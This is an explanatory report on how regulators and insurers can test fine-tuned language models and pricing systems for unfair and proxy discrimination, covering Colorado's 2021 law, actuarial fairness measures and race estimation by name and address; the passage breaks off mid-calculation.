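# Testing fine-tuned language models for discrimination under insurance regulation

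## Insurance decisions, unfair discrimination and general-purpose models

Insurance companies decide whom to cover, how much to charge and which claims to pay, and US law forbids them to discriminate unfairly in these decisions. For decades, the main automated tools they used were scoring models, which turn a fixed list of facts about a person into a number. Insurers now also use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and some train these models further on their own files, which is called fine-tuning. State regulators have begun to ask for evidence that insurers' data and models do not disadvantage people by race or other protected traits, which are those on which the law forbids or limits different treatment. Most methods for producing that evidence predate insurers' use of large language models.

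### From application to claim

A 41-year-old warehouse supervisor applies for disability income insurance, which replaces part of a worker's wages when illness or injury prevents work. Her application gives her age, job, income and medical history. The insurer may ask her doctor for records. It may also buy external consumer data, the regulators' term for information from outside the application, such as credit or purchasing data. An underwriter then accepts her, accepts her but excludes an old back injury, puts her in a class with higher premiums, or turns her down.

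Pricing sets the premium for those terms, starting from the expected cost of claims. If 2 in every 100 people of her age, job and health claim each year, and the average claim costs $30,000, the insurer expects to pay out $600 a year per person insured. It then adds its expenses and a margin.

Three years later she hurts her shoulder and files a claim. A claims examiner checks that the policy was in force, reads the medical reports, decides whether the injury meets the policy's definition of disability, and sets the amount and length of the payments. The work differs in other lines of insurance. Health insurers, for example, often decide whether to pay for a treatment before it takes place, which they call prior authorization. But claims work in nearly every line relies on written text (doctors' letters, call notes, the examiner's own file), while pricing relies on numbers, and insurers have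 first used language models to work with the text.

### Fair and unfair discrimination

Insurers may distinguish between people by risk, and competition more or less forces them to, because an insurer that doesn't is exposed to what economists call adverse selection. Suppose half of an insurer's customers have expected costs of $300 a year and the other half $900. If it charges everyone $600, it will lose its low-risk customers to any rival that offers them $350, and its average cost per customer will then rise towards $900.

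US state laws typically require that insurance rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. Unfair discrimination traditionally means treating people of similar risk differently. Under this rule, an insurer can charge a customer with expected claims of $900 three times as much as one with expected claims of $300, but it can't charge two customers with expected claims of $900 different rates. States also prohibit insurers from using some traits, most notably race, even if those traits predict claims.

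Disparate impact comes from civil rights law, chiefly on employment and housing. It compares groups, whereas the insurance rule compares individuals. A plaintiff must show that a neutral-looking practice harms a protected group more than others, but doesn't have to prove intent. The defendant must then justify the practice. Even a justified practice can be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative exists, meaning another rule that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller gap between groups.

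The two ideas can lead to opposite conclusions on the same facts. Suppose 40% of group A and 20% of group B have an expected cost of $900, and everyone else has an expected cost of $300. If each person pays her expected cost, group A pays $540 on average and group B pays $420. No one pays more than another person of like risk, so these prices satisfy the traditional rule, but a disparate impact claim could start from the $120 gap.

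### Supervisors, and what Colorado set out to forbid

An insurance commissioner or equivalent official in each US state supervises these decisions. In *Artificial Intelligence and State Insurance Regulation*, Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne (2026) trace this arrangement to the federal McCarran-Ferguson Act, which reserves insurance regulation to the states. They add that existing state insurance law applies whether a human or an algorithm makes the decision. All three work for the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose members are the chief insurance regulators of the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five territories. The NAIC writes model laws and bulletins, which bind insurers only in states that adopt them. In the European Union, national authorities supervise insurers, and the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) coordinates their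 work.

Colorado went beyond the traditional rule in 2021, when the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Protecting Consumers from Unfair Discrimination in Insurance Practices* (SB 21-169) became law. Legislators worried that insurers increasingly relied on external consumer data of uneven accuracy, and that this could make insurance more expensive or harder to get for protected classes. The Act covers every stage of an insurer's work, from marketing through underwriting and pricing to claims management. At each stage, an insurer may not unfairly discriminate by race, colour, ethnicity or national origin, by religion or disability, or by sex, gender identity, gender expression or sexual orientation. It also may not use external consumer data, or algorithms and predictive models that draw on such data, in a way that results in such discrimination. External data includes credit scores, social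 media habits, location, purchasing habits, education, occupation and court records.

The Act has a distinctive definition of unfair discrimination. It includes the use of external data that correlates with a protected trait, if this produces a disproportionately negative outcome for the group and that outcome "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses and underwriting costs. In the example above, group A's average premium of $540 matches its average cost, so the gap would probably be allowed. If a model using purchasing data raised the average premium to $600 while costs stayed at $540, the extra $60 would have no basis in losses, and the definition seems intended to cover that kind of excess. The definition therefore falls between the two older ideas. Like disparate impact, it concerns outcomes for groups, but it allows a gap that risk explains.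 It overlaps only partly with what scholars call proxy discrimination, which is roughly different treatment through a neutral-looking input.

The Act leaves the numerical threshold for "reasonable" and the testing methods to rules that the commissioner must adopt for each type of insurance after meeting with insurers and consumer representatives. The state's draft statistical tests and its governance rule both come from this mandate. Insurers do not have to collect data on anyone's race.

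The Act exempts title insurance, surety bonds and most commercial insurance, but it covers small business policies with annual premiums of $10,000 or less. Life, annuity, long-term care and disability insurers may keep using medical, occupational and behavioural information that bears directly on mortality or illness, and need not test it unless it goes into a model that also uses external data. The same holds for long-established practices in settling claims.

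Those exemptions make it uncertain how far the Act covers language models. If the warehouse supervisor's insurer used one only to summarise her doctor's letters, it would not be giving the model any of the listed kinds of external data. Legislators in 2021 had no reason to settle whether the text on which a developer originally trained the model counts as an "information source". The general ban on unfair discrimination would still apply to the insurer, but the duty to test might not. The Act's definition of "algorithm" is also awkward because it covers a process that "informs human decision making", which fits a model that advises an examiner better than one that acts without one.

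### General-purpose models and how insurers adapt them

A scoring model has a formula that an actuary can write on a page. A simple pricing model multiplies a base rate by one factor for each input:

premium = base rate × factor(age) × factor(occupation) × factor(health class)

Anyone with access to the formula can list its inputs, look up each factor, remove one and recalculate. Many insurance models are more complicated, but they still start from a list of inputs.

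The developer of a general-purpose model, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains it on an enormous body of writing to predict what comes next, and then trains it to follow requests. The model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers, called weights, and no single weight represents age or occupation. The version the developer supplies is called the base model. Because the model takes text as input, a doctor's letter that never mentions race may still give it a name, a neighbourhood, a clinic or a turn of phrase that correlates with race, along with the diagnosis.

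An insurer, or a vendor working for it, can adapt a base model in several ways and often combines them. It can write instructions that the system places before every case, such as a direction to list all diagnoses with their dates. It can also use retrieval, in which the system searches a store of documents, such as policy wordings or the underwriting manual, and adds the relevant passages to the input. Fine-tuning, unlike these two methods, changes the model's weights. The insurer might assemble 20,000 closed claim files, each paired with the examiner's decision, and train the model in small steps so that the recorded decision becomes a more probable output for each file. If past examiners were harder on some claimants than on others, the examples contain that pattern too. The insurer can't remove the influence of a set of examples as simply as it can delete a bad instruction or withdraw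 a document from the store, because training spreads that influence across the weights.

A regulator therefore needs to know about the deployment, meaning the whole system in use, including its model version, fine-tuning, instructions, retrieved documents, tools and human review. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a credit-rating agency for insurers, made this point to state regulators in August 2026, according to the minutes of the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026). He cited the UK AI Security Institute's tests of models on multi-step cyberattacks, in which performance rose by 59% without retraining when the institute raised the computing budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). Imsirovic concluded that approving a model may not amount to approving the deployment.

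### Three forms of deployment

Language models enter insurance decisions in three main ways, and the evidence that a test must gather differs between them.

In *extraction*, the model turns documents into data for another model or rule. It might use the supervisor's medical records to fill in fields for diagnosis, date and medication, and an ordinary scoring model would then work out her risk class from those fields. Discrimination could enter if the extraction model missed or misread facts more often in one group's files. Testing the scoring model alone would not catch this, because it would treat the data consistently even where the data were wrong.

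In *recommendation*, the model proposes an answer and a person decides. It might suggest that the shoulder injury does not meet the policy's definition, and the examiner would accept or reject that. A test has to cover both the suggestion and the final decision, since a reviewer may correct a skewed suggestion, accept it without scrutiny, or introduce a bias of her own. Imsirovic asked whether reviewers have enough information, time and authority to question a result. He raised this question even about claim summaries and extracted medical data, where a person is still formally in charge.

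In *autonomous action*, the system approves, denies, pays or reroutes a case before anyone has looked at it. The industry uses the term "agentic AI" for software that works through a series of steps and uses tools towards a goal. Imsirovic reserved the strictest controls, including a log of every action and a way to reverse it, for such systems when they pay claims or make underwriting decisions.

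### How far insurers use language models

Survey figures on AI use in insurance reveal little about the use of language models. The NAIC's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Underwriting and Pricing of Insurance Policies* (2025), testimony to New York legislators, reports that 92% of health insurers, 88% of auto insurers, 70% of home insurers and 58% of life insurers use AI, plan to use it or are exploring it. But the auto report dates from December 2022 and the home and life reports from 2023, before most insurers could have used a language model in their work. The health and life surveys also counted generalized linear models, a standard statistical technique in pricing, as AI, while the auto and home surveys did not.

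The health survey is the most recent and most detailed. Sixteen states ran it in the winter of 2024–25, and 78 of the 93 companies that answered were using AI or machine learning. *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, by DeFrain, Andrews and colleagues, counts the techniques companies used for each function in individual health insurance. Language models made up 49 of 442 entries, or 11%, about half the count for ensembles, which combine many simpler models. Nine companies used language models in managing patients' use of care, nine in marketing, seven in prior authorization, two in deciding claims, and none in pricing or plan design.

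Of 84 companies, 54 told the states that none of their algorithms ran without human intervention. Another 27 said that 5% or less of their algorithms did, and three said 20% or more. At least some algorithms suggested an answer to a person at 57 companies, and some only supplied information at 65. These answers cover every kind of AI except generalized linear models. The percentages are based on the number of algorithms, not cases, so one automated approval system that handles most of a company's requests might appear as a few per cent.

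Among the 76 companies in the individual market, 29 had AI in production that reviewed prior authorization requests for approval, and four had AI that reviewed them for denial. One insurer described a model that either approves a request or passes it to a human. This is less harsh than automated denial, but it can still treat groups unequally if patients in one group get instant approval more often while patients in another group with the same need have to wait.

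More recent evidence is thinner. Insurance Journal (2026) reported on an AM Best survey of insurers, which found that live use of AI is most evident in IT, administration, underwriting and claims. Yet Imsirovic told regulators in August that companies typically say they do not use AI for underwriting, or that they monitor it if they do. He said insurers mostly use AI in underwriting to turn unstructured documents into structured data, and in claims to prepare summaries for adjusters. Some companies may not think of these uses as AI making underwriting or claims decisions, which could explain the mismatch. Agentic systems were still mostly in early pilots, in low-stakes roles such as answering common questions. His account was based on conversations, and AM Best has no formal process for collecting data on AI governance.

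The best figures on fine-tuning are European. EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) covered 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds used generative AI, mostly still as proofs of concept. EIOPA (2026) noted that these insurers rely heavily on outside providers, either buying finished products or building on pre-trained models. According to the law firm DLA Piper, 21% of respondents said they fine-tune, 27% use neither fine-tuning nor retrieval, and 84 of the 957 use cases were agentic. Another firm's summary, RPC's *Generative AI EU Market Survey*, put 64% of use cases in the back office. The figures do not show how many fine-tuned models are used in decisions about customers.

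In *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, Humphreys (2025) reported that 63 of 84 health insurers test the outcomes of their algorithms for bias, and 32 use statistical methods to infer protected traits such as race. The techniques they named mostly compare rates of favourable outcomes, or error rates, between groups. Such comparisons suit a model that gives every applicant a score or a yes-or-no decision, using the same inputs and a formula that stays the same until someone changes it. Insurers may now also use a fine-tuned language model that reads whole letters. Its output can shift with their wording, and the vendor can replace the base model underneath the insurer's fine-tuning. A test built for a scoring model may not show how such a model behaves.

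## Theory: what proxy discrimination is and what a test of it must show

Proxy discrimination has no agreed definition. Lawyers tend to define it by why an input is useful to the insurer, and actuaries by how the insurer calculates its prices. Computer scientists mostly compare results between groups. These approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the same prices discriminate, and each needs different data.

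### Why a neutral input is useful

*Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) describes proxy discrimination as a subset of disparate impact in which a practice is useful to the firm at least partly because it disproportionately affects a protected group. The distinction matters in insurance because state insurance laws generally do not provide for disparate impact claims. Lenders who refused to serve Black neighbourhoods to avoid Black customers discriminated by proxy deliberately, but an insurer can do so unknowingly if a forbidden trait predicts insurance claims and a permitted input is correlated with that trait.

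Their main example is a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans' access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which strongly predict certain cancers. Members are more likely than other people to have a family history of these cancers, so membership carries genetic information that predicts claims. If the insurer added each applicant's real genetic risk to the model, membership would probably stop predicting claims. The insurer is therefore discriminating by proxy on genetics. It is probably not doing so on race, even if the surcharge falls mostly on Black applicants, because membership would predict claims just as well in a model that included race.

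One can test for proxy discrimination in the example by adding the trait to the model and checking whether the input loses predictive power. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) connects this logic to omitted-variable bias, a standard problem in statistics, and finds the same logic in the regressions that Colorado's insurance division drafted in 2023.

Whether better data would solve the problem depends on why the trait predicts claims. Prince and Schwarcz distinguish causal, opaque and indirect cases. The gene for Huntington's disease is a causal case. It causes the disease, so a model without genetic test results will give weight to substitutes, such as visits to a support group's website, and no other data can make them redundant. The link between sex and car accidents is an opaque case. Sex predicts accidents partly because young women drive more carefully than young men,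 and insurers have found care hard to measure. Once a tracking device records sudden stops, a stand-in for sex may no longer improve the model's predictions. In an indirect case, the missing fact is easy to measure but nobody has supplied it. For example, a hiring model might use viewing habits as a clue to sex, and sex as a clue to height, only because no one recorded the applicants' heights. One trait can fall under all three cases, as sex does when it predicts life expectancy through hormones, through social roles that are hard to quantify, and through smoking.

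They conclude that banning a trait and its obvious stand-ins does little to stop machine learning models from discriminating by proxy, because the models will learn to use less obvious ones. They consider this virtually inevitable when the trait carries predictive information that no permitted data capture more directly. That condition is demanding, and they concede that it is immensely difficult, perhaps impossible, to predict how likely a particular model is to discriminate this way.

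### The discrimination-free price

Actuaries have put a related idea into formulas. Let Y be a person's claims cost, X the information that the insurer may use, and D the protected trait. E[Y | X] then means the average cost among people with the same X. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, define three prices:

best-estimate price: μ(X, D) = E[Y | X, D]

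unawareness price: μ(X) = E[Y | X]

discrimination-free price: h*(X) = Σ μ(X, d) × P*(d), summed over the groups d

The unawareness price is the best estimate an insurer can make without the trait. The discrimination-free price weights each group d by P*(d), which is the same for every customer regardless of her X. The simplest choice for P*(d) is the group's share of the insurer's customers.

Suppose that an insurer's customers live in two areas of equal size. Group A makes up 80% of area 1 and 20% of area 2, and everyone else belongs to group B. A member of A has an expected cost of 100 and a member of B 200, wherever they live. The insurer may not use group, so it deletes that column from its data and prices by area:

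area 1: 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 200 = 120

area 2: 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 200 = 180

Nobody's cost depends on where she lives, yet people in area 2 pay 60 more. Deleting the column did not help, because claims in area 2 still cost more on average, and they do so only because more members of B live there. The weights of 0.8 and 0.2 are the probabilities of belonging to each group given the area, so the price includes a guess at the customer's group. The discrimination-free price uses the groups' overall shares instead, which are 50% each:

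both areas: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 200 = 150

To make this correction, the insurer needs the 100 and the 200, and it can't work them out without claims records that include each person's group. Records by area give only the averages of 120 and 180. Those averages would be the same if group made no difference and area 2 had worse roads, and then 120 and 180 would be the right prices. Insurers rarely hold data on race. One partial remedy is to estimate race from names and addresses, although *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) warns that such estimates can distort the results. Another, in *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025), is to calculate the price from privacy-protected trait data.

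Area had no effect of its own in this example, but most real inputs do. Lindholm and colleagues give an illustrative health portfolio in which 85% of smokers are women and women claim more often than men. The unawareness price is based on 0.229 claims a year for a smoker and 0.176 for a non-smoker, and the discrimination-free price on 0.200 and 0.184. Smokers still pay more, but the difference in expected claims falls from 0.053 to 0.016 because much of it came from sex. The discrimination-free figures add up to 110.77 expected claims across the portfolio, against 112 actual claims, so the insurer would undercharge by about 1%. It can close that gap by giving women a weight of 48.3% instead of their actual share of 44.8%.

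*What is fair?* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by the same four researchers, proposes a definition that does not depend on any one formula. It compares two portfolios with the same mix of groups, the same mix of inputs and the same costs for each combination of group and inputs, which differ only in how closely the inputs track the trait. A pricing method avoids proxy discrimination if it gives a person the same price in both. The area-based method fails because it would charge 150 everywhere if the groups were spread evenly across areas. The unawareness price can produce proxy discrimination in a real portfolio only if the inputs carry information about the trait and the trait still affects expected cost among people with the same inputs. If a tracking device captured everything about driving that sex could predict, a correlation between its data and sex would not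 cause proxy discrimination.

This definition does not require any group to be worse off. In the two-area example, members of A pay 132 on average and cost 100, while members of B pay 168 and cost 200. Prince and Schwarcz would probably still find proxy discrimination against B, whose members pay more because area is correlated with group. Colorado's definition would probably not cover this case, because it requires the harm to a group to exceed what losses and other costs explain, and B's members pay less than they cost.

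Avoiding proxy discrimination also makes prices less accurate. Lindholm and colleagues simulated health insurance in which women aged 20 to 40 had extra costs from pregnancy. The mean squared error of the price, a measure of how far it is from actual claims, was 100 when the insurer used sex, 197 when it ignored sex and 218 when it charged the discrimination-free price.

### Comparing groups, and why the measures conflict

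The most popular measures in machine learning compare groups. For a price π, they are:

statistical parity: π is independent of D

equalized odds: π is independent of D, given Y

predictive parity: Y is independent of D, given π

Statistical parity requires the two groups to have the same distribution of prices. Equalized odds requires this only among people with the same actual claims. Predictive parity requires the groups to have the same distribution of claims among people who pay the same price.

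A change to the two-area example shows how these measures conflict. The prices are still 120 and 180, but cost now depends only on a medical condition that the insurer may take into account. People without the condition have a 12% chance of a claim for 1,000, and people with it have an 18% chance. The groups are equal in size, and 20% of A and 80% of B have the condition. Each person now pays her own expected cost, and knowing her group would not improve the prediction, so there is no proxy discrimination. Predictive parity also holds, since anyone who pays 120 has a 12% chance of a claim, whichever group she belongs to. But statistical parity fails, because members of A pay 132 on average and members of B pay 168. Equalized odds also fail, because among people who go on to claim, members of A had paid about 136 on average and members of B about 171.

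The insurer could restore statistical parity by charging everyone 150. That would break predictive parity, because members of A cost 132 on average and members of B cost 168. No price based on the condition alone can satisfy both measures.

A price can fail all three measures without any proxy discrimination, as Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) proved with a constructed case in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*. Average cost depends on one permitted input, and the spread of costs around that average depends on another. Given both inputs, the trait does not help predict costs, but it has a correlation of 0.1 with the first input and 0.9 with the second. The obvious price is the average cost, which uses only the first input. Prices then differ between groups because of the 0.1 correlation, and the costs of people who pay the same price vary more in some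 groups than in others because of the 0.9 correlation. Lindholm and colleagues admit that the case is unrealistic, but they use it to raise a practical objection. These correlations depend on who buys from each company, so under statistical parity one insurer could use an input that its rival had to drop.

If the measures conflict, a supervisor may want to know how badly a price fails each of them. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, separate two quantities, both of which run from 0 to 1:

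demographic unfairness: UF = Var(E[π | D]) / Var(π)

proxy discrimination: PD = min E[(π − c − Σ v(d) × μ(X, d))²] / Var(π)

UF is the share of the variation in prices that lies between groups. PD measures how far the price is from the nearest one that avoids proxy discrimination. To find that nearest price, the analyst chooses a constant c and a weight v(d) for each group, with weights that are not negative and add up to no more than 1. The two examples come out like this:

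| | Cost depends on group; insurer prices by area | Cost depends on condition; insurer prices by condition |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | 120 and 180 | 120 and 180 |
| Average price, A and B | 132 and 168 | 132 and 168 |
| Average cost, A and B | 100 and 200 | 132 and 168 |
| Demographic unfairness (UF) | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Proxy discrimination (PD) | 1 | 0 |

An auditor who saw only the prices and each customer's group could not tell the two insurers apart, even though proxy discrimination causes all of the price variation at one and none at the other. The auditor would also need to know what people in each group cost to insure. Lindholm and colleagues had such data for a real insurance portfolio, with ethnicity as the protected trait, and found substantial proxy discrimination affecting one ethnic group.

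### What actuaries dispute

Frees and Huang (2023), in *The Discriminating (Pricing) Actuary*, break indirect discrimination into three elements: a neutral-looking input that correlates with a protected trait, a disproportionate disadvantage for the protected group, and the lack of a legitimate business need. Lindholm and colleagues argue that the first two should be kept separate, since either can occur without the other. In their 2024 simulation, once age and sex were correlated strongly enough, the discrimination-free price produced a larger gap between men's and women's average premiums than any other price they compared.

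The sharper disagreement concerns a remedy. Frees and Huang describe a method for an actuary who wants prices with no correlation to the trait at all. It subtracts from each person's input the average for her group:

price = average cost + b × (input − group's average input)

Here b is the effect of the input in a model that also includes the trait. In the medical condition example, b is 60 and the group averages are 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. Members of A pay 138 without the condition and 198 with it, while members of B pay 102 and 162. Both groups now average 150, but members of A pay 36 more than members of B with the same condition status because of their group.

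Lindholm and colleagues object that such adjustments depend explicitly on the protected trait, so an insurer that used them to remove proxy discrimination would introduce direct discrimination unless the adjusted inputs had their own justification. They make the same criticism of newer techniques that adjust inputs or prices until the groups match. Frees and Huang also describe an alternative by the economists Pope and Sydnor, which keeps the trait in the model when estimating b and then sets it to its average value for everyone. In the examples, this method gives 150 in both areas but leaves 120 and 180 for the medical condition. Lindholm and colleagues regard it as essentially their own method, while Frees and Huang point out that its prices can still differ between groups on average. Both sides' mathematics is correct, but they disagree about whether people with the same permitted facts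 should pay the same or groups should pay the same on average.

European law leans towards equal treatment of people with the same facts. *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (2026) notes that the EU requires equal premiums for a man and a woman with the same risk profile but permits inputs that correlate with sex. Under the Commission's guidelines, which Frees and Huang quote, such inputs must be "true risk factors in their own right". The medical condition would meet this requirement, unlike area in the first example, but an insurer would again need data on the trait to know that.

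Actuaries also disagree about whether to rely on causal assumptions. Some trace the causal routes by which a trait affects a premium and remove only the objectionable ones. Lindholm and colleagues avoid causal assumptions because many correlations come from the make-up of a portfolio, and because insurers can't observe everything that matters, such as a driver's state of mind. Another actuary, R. G. Thomas, raised the issue of commercial pricing in a published discussion of Frees and Huang's article. Insurers often charge more to customers who seem willing to pay more, for instance at renewal. Risk cannot explain that part of the premium, so a test of the cost model alone would miss it.

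Work in 2026 has moved from choosing one definition towards measuring the trade-offs of each. Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026), in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, study how much the make-up of price classes can differ between protected groups. They prove that below a certain level of difference, some premiums must depart from individual risk. In the example with the medical condition, putting everyone in one class would move every premium by 30. They also show that two tariffs with the same difference in make-up can need very different departures from risk to reach the same target for each group, so a single summary number is not enough. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) offers another way to calculate discrimination-free prices, including for several protected traits at once.

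Researchers who agree on a definition can still reach opposite results if they calculate standard errors differently. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *A four-step framework*, Huang tested 34 insurers on Illinois postcode data. Using the usual formula for standard errors, she found no evidence of proxy discrimination at any of them. After she corrected the formula, all 34 showed a statistically significant effect. Huang presents this as an illustration of the method because the data were neighbourhood averages and estimates of race.

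### When the input is free text

To use any of these formulas, someone must first divide the facts into X and D. In a pricing table, the trait is a column that the insurer can delete. In a doctor's letter, the trait may be part of the permitted information. The letter about the warehouse supervisor calls her "she", gives her name and address, and may mention a pregnancy. Removing names and pronouns would still leave cues in the diagnoses, the clinic and the doctor's writing style. Frees and Huang distinguished an identifiable proxy, such as a postcode, from one that an algorithm assembles out of many variables. Language models make assembled proxies much easier to create and harder to find.

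Removing every cue would not be right either. Lindholm and colleagues contrast a customer's native language, which can track race closely and has little direct effect on claims, with diabetes, which is more common in some ethnic groups but also predicts medical costs. A letter can reveal native language through its phrasing and diabetes through a stated diagnosis, and an insurer has good reason to use only the diagnosis. Some medical facts also can't be interpreted properly without knowing the protected trait. In their 2022 discussion paper, the same researchers mention waist-to-hip ratio, which is a permitted input for health predictions but depends on sex, age and race. A model may misinterpret this ratio if the file gives no sign of the patient's sex.

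A language model has no coefficient for a clinic or a turn of phrase, so it is not obvious which input to examine with Prince and Schwarcz's check for a loss of predictive power. An auditor could label a sample of letters for features she suspects are proxies, such as signs of a second language, and test those, but she would learn nothing about features she had not thought of.

The discrimination-free price has a further problem because it requires an expected cost for every combination of inputs and trait. Lindholm and colleagues give the example of an input that records a degree from a girls' college. No man has one, so the data contain no expected cost for a man with that degree, and the average over both sexes can't be calculated. They suggest dropping the input or relying on an assumption that no data can check. Such gaps are rare in a table with a few broad categories but would be routine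 in letters, since almost no man's file is full of the word "she". Almost no two letters are the same, either, so an insurer can't just average the costs of people with identical files. It could reduce each letter to a few fields and apply the formulas to those, but then it would also have to test the step that produced the fields.

What Y represents also depends on the data used for fine-tuning. A pricing model predicts claims cost, and an insurer can check those predictions against later claims. A model fine-tuned on closed claim files predicts examiners' decisions. If examiners too often doubted reports of pain from members of group B, any wording that correlates with B helps the model predict those decisions. This resembles proxy discrimination as Prince and Schwarcz define it, except that the proxy helps the model repeat the examiners' mistake. To detect the mistake, an auditor would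 need an independent judgement of which claims deserved payment.

### What outputs alone can show

Some definitions still apply without a list of inputs because they refer only to results. The table lists what a tester needs in addition to a system's outputs.

| Definition | Evidence needed besides the outputs |
|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Each person's trait, or an estimate of it |
| Equalized odds and predictive parity | The trait, and later claims or a judgement of the correct decision |
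| Colorado's statutory definition | The trait, and losses and other costs for each group |
| Actuarial proxy discrimination | The trait, and the expected cost for each group given the permitted facts |
| Prince and Schwarcz's definition | The trait, the outcome, and a particular neutral input to examine |

Only statistical parity can be tested from outputs and group membership alone. The test works equally well on a scoring model and a fine-tuned language model because it doesn't require access to the model's internals. But it can't establish proxy discrimination, as the example of the two insurers with identical prices shows. Equalized odds and predictive parity don't require access to the internals either, but they do require data on claims, and an insurer never learns what claims a rejected applicant would have made.

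The 2026 measure of proxy discrimination is promising for testing language models because it uses the price a system produces and does not depend on how the system produced it. The difficulty is estimating expected costs by group, because an auditor would still need a defined set of permitted facts, such as age, occupation and coded diagnoses. If the language model found a real sign of risk in a letter and the diagnosis codes omitted that sign, the resulting price difference could look like discrimination.

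The 2024 definition, which compares two portfolios, is harder to apply. A tester would have to retrain the system on a population in which the inputs were less closely related to the trait. An insurer could try this by reweighting its own fine-tuning examples, but it cannot reweight the text the developer used to train the base model.

Searching a model for every possible cue is also impractical. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) note in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* that the number of possible test cases grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, which makes unstructured text especially hard to cover. They add that some existing methods of finding a less discriminatory alternative work on a limited set of categories but not on text. Their proposed method uses statistical parity. A claimant would train as few as seven small models on a sample of the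 developer's data, then estimate how small a gap between groups a large model could achieve without losing accuracy. Cen and colleagues have so far tested the method only on synthetic data.

A tester can also change one detail in a file, such as a name, and submit it again. The tester doesn't need a cost model or to know which group anyone belongs to. This test can show that the system responds to that name in that file, but not how much of the gap between real groups comes from the diagnoses, places and phrasing that the tester left unchanged.

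## Statistical tests on insurers' own decisions

An insurer can measure the gap between real groups with an outcome test, which compares its past decisions by race. The insurer needs a record of each decision, an estimate of each applicant's race, and a list of facts that may legitimately explain a difference. It doesn't need to know how the system reached the decision. Colorado's insurance division drafted a detailed rule for such tests in 2023 but has not adopted it. New York has expected similar tests since 2024 without setting a pass mark, and the District of Columbia has compared premiums by race across 23 car insurers.

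### Colorado's draft rule

The Colorado Division of Insurance's draft regulation, *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*, would have applied to life insurers that use external consumer data, or models drawing on it, in underwriting. Each year, an insurer would have had to estimate the race of everyone who had applied since it first used external data. It would then have compared approval rates and premiums between groups and traced any large gap to particular variables. Mayer Brown's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers* (2023) dates the draft's release to 27 September 2023. The first reports would have been due on 1 April 2024.

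The draft covers only race and ethnicity, although the 2021 Act also protects sex, disability, religion and other traits. It also leaves out insurers that rely entirely on what it calls traditional underwriting factors, which include prescription history and the medical information that applicants supply on paper or digitally. An insurer that used a language model only to read such information would therefore not have to run the tests. An insurer that also bought credit data on some applicants would have to test its decisions on those applicants, and the results would include any effect of the language model.

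### Estimating race from a name and address

Insurers do not collect data on race, so the draft tells them to estimate it with Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG). The method combines three pieces of information:

P(race | surname, first name, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(first name | race) × P(place | race)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The analyst calculates the product on the right for each group, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the probabilities add up to 1. Census tables supply the racial make-up of common surnames and small areas. Multiplying the terms assumes that, within each group, a person's names are independent of where she lives, which is only roughly true.

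Suppose the warehouse supervisor from the first section applies for life insurance. With invented figures, the calculation looks like this:

| Group | Share of people with her surname | Her first name, per 1,000 in group | Her area, per million in group | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.40 | 2 | 1 | 0.80 | 11.5% |
| Black | 0.50 | 3 | 4 | 6.00 | 86.2% |
| Hispanic | 0.06 | 1 | 2 | 0.12 | 1.7% |
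| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.04 | 1 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.6% |

An insurer that assigns each person the most probable race would count her as Black. Suppose she moved to an area where 4 in every million White people live, along with 1 in every million Black people, 1 in every million Hispanic people and 2 in every million Asians and Pacific Islanders. The same name would then give a 66% probability that she is White and a 31% probability that she is Black, so the move alone would change her label to White.

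Estimates like these can be right on average and still wrong about many individuals. The DC Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking's *Report on Market Conduct Examination*, which used BIFSG on car insurance records, explains that if a method is well calibrated, 90% of the people it gives a 90% probability of being Hispanic describe themselves as Hispanic. The label is wrong for the other 10%. By the same logic, it would be wrong for about 14% of people with the supervisor's profile at her first address and 34% at her second.

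The error rate is therefore low where names are distinctive and neighbourhoods segregated, and higher elsewhere, so a rate measured on one set of people may not hold for an insurer's applicants. According to the DC report, Ioan Voicu of the US Treasury proposed and validated adding first names to an older method that used only surnames and addresses. The report gives no error rate for its own labels, and the department could not have calculated one because the insurers had no record of anyone's actual race. The report states that 19,069 of 322,329 addresses, or 6%, could not be matched to a census block, so the labels for those people were based on names alone.

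The American Academy of Actuaries (2023), the US profession's public policy body, told Colorado that the choice between the 2010 and 2020 censuses, or between single race labels and probabilities, could change whether an insurer is found to discriminate. Colorado's draft asks for race as "dummy variables", which normally take the value 0 or 1, but has no rule for converting a probability of 86% to either value.

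Random errors in the labels make a gap look smaller. Suppose an insurer approves 80% of White and 75% of Black applicants. If 20% of the people it labels Black are White, and 10% of those it labels White are Black, the approval rates by label are:

labelled White: 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 75% = 79.5%

labelled Black: 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 80% = 76%

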